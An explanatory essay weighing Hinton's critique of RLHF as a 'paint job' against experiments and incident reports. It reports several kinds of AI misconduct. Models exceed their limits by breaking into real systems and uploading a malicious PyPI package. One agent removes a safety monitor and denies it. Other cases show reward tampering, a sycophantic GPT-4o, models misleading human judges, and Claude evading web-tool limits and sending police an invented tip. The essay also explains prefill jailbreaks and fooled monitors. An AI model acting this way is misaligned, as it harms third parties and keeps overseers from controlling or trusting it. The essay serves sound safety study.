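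One passage of OpenAI's new Model Spec comes close to a criticism of plain RLHF. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail where people most need it, in cases they didn't fully anticipate. A rater's choice between two answers records roughly that kind of approval. Under the Spec, the model should also consider how users might respond with more information or more time to think, without making the decision for them.

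Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, is not convinced that the revision changes much. He still sees the Spec as a set of rules for action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character. He also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. If he is right, the examples give models a poor basis for learning the judgment that OpenAI wants them to generalise.

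### What is left of Hinton's criticism

Hinton's complaint about fixing faults one at a time has less force against these methods, because a principle such as honesty covers cases that nobody listed. Many faults remain, though. In OpenAI's tests, its later GPT-5 models complied with the Model Spec at rates in the mid-to-high 80 per cent range. When the company published the new version of the Spec, it admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it and said it was testing new ways to teach the values (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

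Hidden faults remain a serious problem. An AI judge that sees only a model's answer can be fooled by appearances, as a person can. Scalable oversight aims to fix this, but so far it has helped least with the tasks that people find hardest to judge. OpenAI says it wants its models to be honest and to accept oversight, but Constantin notes that, a week before the new Spec came out, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

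The commercial motive hasn't changed either. OpenAI and Anthropic write their own principles, train their own models on them and sell the results. But publishing the principles lets customers compare the model they bought with a written description, which the buyer in Hinton's story couldn't do. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic also promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions.

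Hinton's demand for guarantees applies fully to the newer methods. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that Claude might not always live up to it. But the methods resemble Hinton's own proposal for AI with maternal instincts, because both are meant to make a model care about people instead of containing it. Models trained this way are also just as open to retraining by someone else. Leike writes that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart.

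## What experiments show about the depth of RLHF

Hinton and the defenders of RLHF disagree on three points that experiments can test: whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, whether training changes a model deeply, and whether it hides faults from the people checking for them. Few of the experiments isolate RLHF, because developers now mix it with other kinds of training, so it matters in each case what the researchers trained.

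### Does good behaviour carry over?

InstructGPT generalized from its training to languages and tasks that its raters had hardly covered, but it only wrote text. Companies now also use models as agents that run programs and visit websites to carry out long tasks. Raters' preferences between chat replies give little direct guidance about what an agent should do when a server denies it access.

Some agents have behaved much worse than their behavior in chat would suggest. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model wrote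 repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time. The models in the original tests had been told to attack something, which ordinary users rarely ask for. Those tests also ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in the public versions, so there was little to stop the models' trained behaviour from affecting the outside world.

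Anthropic also found that adding more alignment training to the reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, such as Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence, on a test not used in training. Defenders of RLHF describe this kind of carry-over beyond the training data, although Anthropic's alignment training goes well beyond plain RLHF.

Training can also spread bad behaviour beyond the tasks where a model learned it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. It also tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training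 nor the public Claude models did anything as bad. This before-and-after comparison makes the result much stronger evidence about training than any incident. However, it is evidence about reinforcement learning in general rather than RLHF specifically, because the model learned to cheat from flawed training tasks, not from human raters.

A smaller case from February 2026 shows how a reward can teach a behavior that only resembles the intended one. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, apparently because other tasks had mentioned one. The model had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, much as InstructGPT had learned to give evasive answers, such as the one about a pumpkin. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

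These results count against the picture of a finger in a dyke, because training on a few dozen tasks changed behaviour in situations that looked nothing like them. They do support a different complaint Hinton could make, that developers can't reliably tell beforehand which lessons will carry over to new situations. The 30% failure rate also shows that the training is far from guaranteed to work.

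### Does training change the model deeply?

Researchers have measured depth by how far into an answer the effect of training lasts, and by what changes inside the network.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how the effect of safety training varies along a model's answer. They studied early versions of Llama and Gemma, two families of models whose weights anyone can download. Llama's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its replies to a set of 330 harmful requests. The researchers then took the base model, which had no safety training, and started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. The base model could already continue a refusal, because in ordinary text a refusal is usually followed by more refusal. Adding five words was thus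 enough to get most of the reduction in harmful answers that safety training provides, a result that closely fits Hinton's description of RLHF as a paint job.

A little arithmetic explains how such a model can pass its tests:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

Suppose a model starts a harmful answer 50% of the time and, once started, continues it 80% of the time, so that it gives a harmful answer 40% of the time. If training cuts only the first figure, to 0.1%, harmful answers fall to 0.08%. The model looks safe, but if anything gets it past the opening words, it will still continue 80% of the time. In the real models, the chat version diverged from the base model much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over the later ones. Llama's chat version went on to give harmful content 42% of the time when an answer already contained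 five harmful tokens, and 57% of the time when it contained 40.

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the training examples. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then break off. RLHF doesn't fill this gap, because once a model reliably opens with a refusal, the reward model almost never scores a continuation of a harmful opening. The reweighting rule for RLHF's ideal result would also favour breaking off if the reward model scored that higher than continuing. The shallowness therefore comes from the answers sampled in training, which developers can change.

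To supply the missing examples, Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 256 harmful requests with replies that started harmfully and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. After this training, the model continued harmfully 3% of the time when its reply began with five harmful tokens, and 4.5% of the time when it began with 40. It also became more resistant to attacks that the new examples did not contain. On one set of requests, strings of characters that a program had optimised to defeat refusals worked 66% of the time before the extra training and 19% afterwards. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary requests fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

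So Hinton was right about these models, and more training of a broadly similar kind repaired much of the fault. Later work points the same way. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two versions of direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from the same sort of comparisons as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. It reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state separates harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer goes on, although the signal is strong only at the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The model therefore had information about harm all along that was poorly reflected in its visible behaviour.

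Later fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, but it can also easily change other broad traits, so this doesn't show that RLHF is unusually superficial.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

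Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the models. This tool splits a network's internal activity into separate features, in this case 2.1 million, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. They picked out the features that became more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened each in turn to see how the answers changed. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better.

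The shift was just as easy to reverse. Retraining the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code cut its malicious answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice cut them to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. This result is the closest experimental match to Hinton's painted rusty car, because the malicious answers had almost disappeared but some of the original fault remained. Wang and colleagues warn that so little retraining may not correct other kinds of misalignment.

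The researchers also tested whether earlier safety training protected models from later harmful training. When the harmful training used example answers, a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. When the harmful training used reinforcement learning, on a different OpenAI model, the safety-trained version became less misaligned than the version trained without safety data.

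Two follow-ups trace these personas back to pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. They made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers by strengthening single features. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a persona found in a model before the bad training, which makes it more likely that the persona is a cause and not just a by-product.

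These experiments are good evidence for Hinton's view that a model which can predict every kind of author keeps every kind of personality available. They also give some support to his advice to keep serial killers' diaries out of the training data. But paint is a poor comparison, because a small amount of training changed answers across many subjects at once by changing how active a few internal features were. Such a change can be broad as well as fragile, and "superficial" describes only its fragility.

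### Does it hide faults from the people checking?

The best-known experiment on this question comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers applied RLHF to two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. They then had people judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often the judges were wrong and how often they accepted an incorrect answer.

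| Task and source of reward | Judges' errors, before and after RLHF | Incorrect answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After RLHF, the judges approved of more answers, though the models were hardly more often correct. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that failed the full set of tests but passed the few simple ones that judges tried. These results strongly support Hinton's criticism that RLHF is a paint job.

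The figures are now weak evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the RLHF setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The programming result has a further weakness. The model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, so it was practising almost exactly the trick that later fooled the judges. Chandna and colleagues dispute the experimental evidence, but not the general point that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

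A better example is an update to GPT-4o, a product that millions of people used. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

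The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required before a release measured flattery. A small group of users also tried the new version in a trial and seemed to like it. Such trials count thumbs-up ratings among their measures, so flattery could raise the trial results as well as the new reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

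This episode supports Hinton's worry about a seller who judges a car by whether buyers like the look of it. But the flattery was not well hidden, since some experts sensed a problem before release and OpenAI could see within days that something was wrong. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, reinforcement learning with a better reward had been suppressing the flattery until then.

The problem is harder when checking agents, because the checker may be another AI. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated convinced the monitor too. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its reply. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents, and no sign that human ratings had taught the model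 this habit.

Looking inside a model can reveal faults that its answers don't. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when as little as 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero on their test for malicious answers. In Hinton's terms, they could detect rust under the paint. However, they already knew which feature to watch, and researchers looking for an unfamiliar fault would not.

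### Tracing an incident to its cause

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder misbehaviour than the break-ins. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Claude sent the police an invented tip in one test. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and the company briefed the White House.

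Such a list does not prove that RLHF failed. For example, Claude may have submitted the sensitive form because pretraining text is full of people filling in forms, or because raters had preferred replies that got on with the job. Reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks may have rewarded finishing whatever the consequences, or the instructions may never have said that the website was off limits. Any of these would explain the same click. All the model's training goes into one set of weights, and the record of the incident does not show what each stage contributed.

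An incident also can't show whether RLHF caused a problem or reduced it. To find out, a developer would need to put a version of the model without RLHF, or with a different version of it, in the same situation many times. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand tasks might have done so fifty times without RLHF. Even with its own training records, Anthropic could not find a definitive cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found examples of this reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on.

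Methods for testing how deeply RLHF changes a model are only starting to appear. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper.
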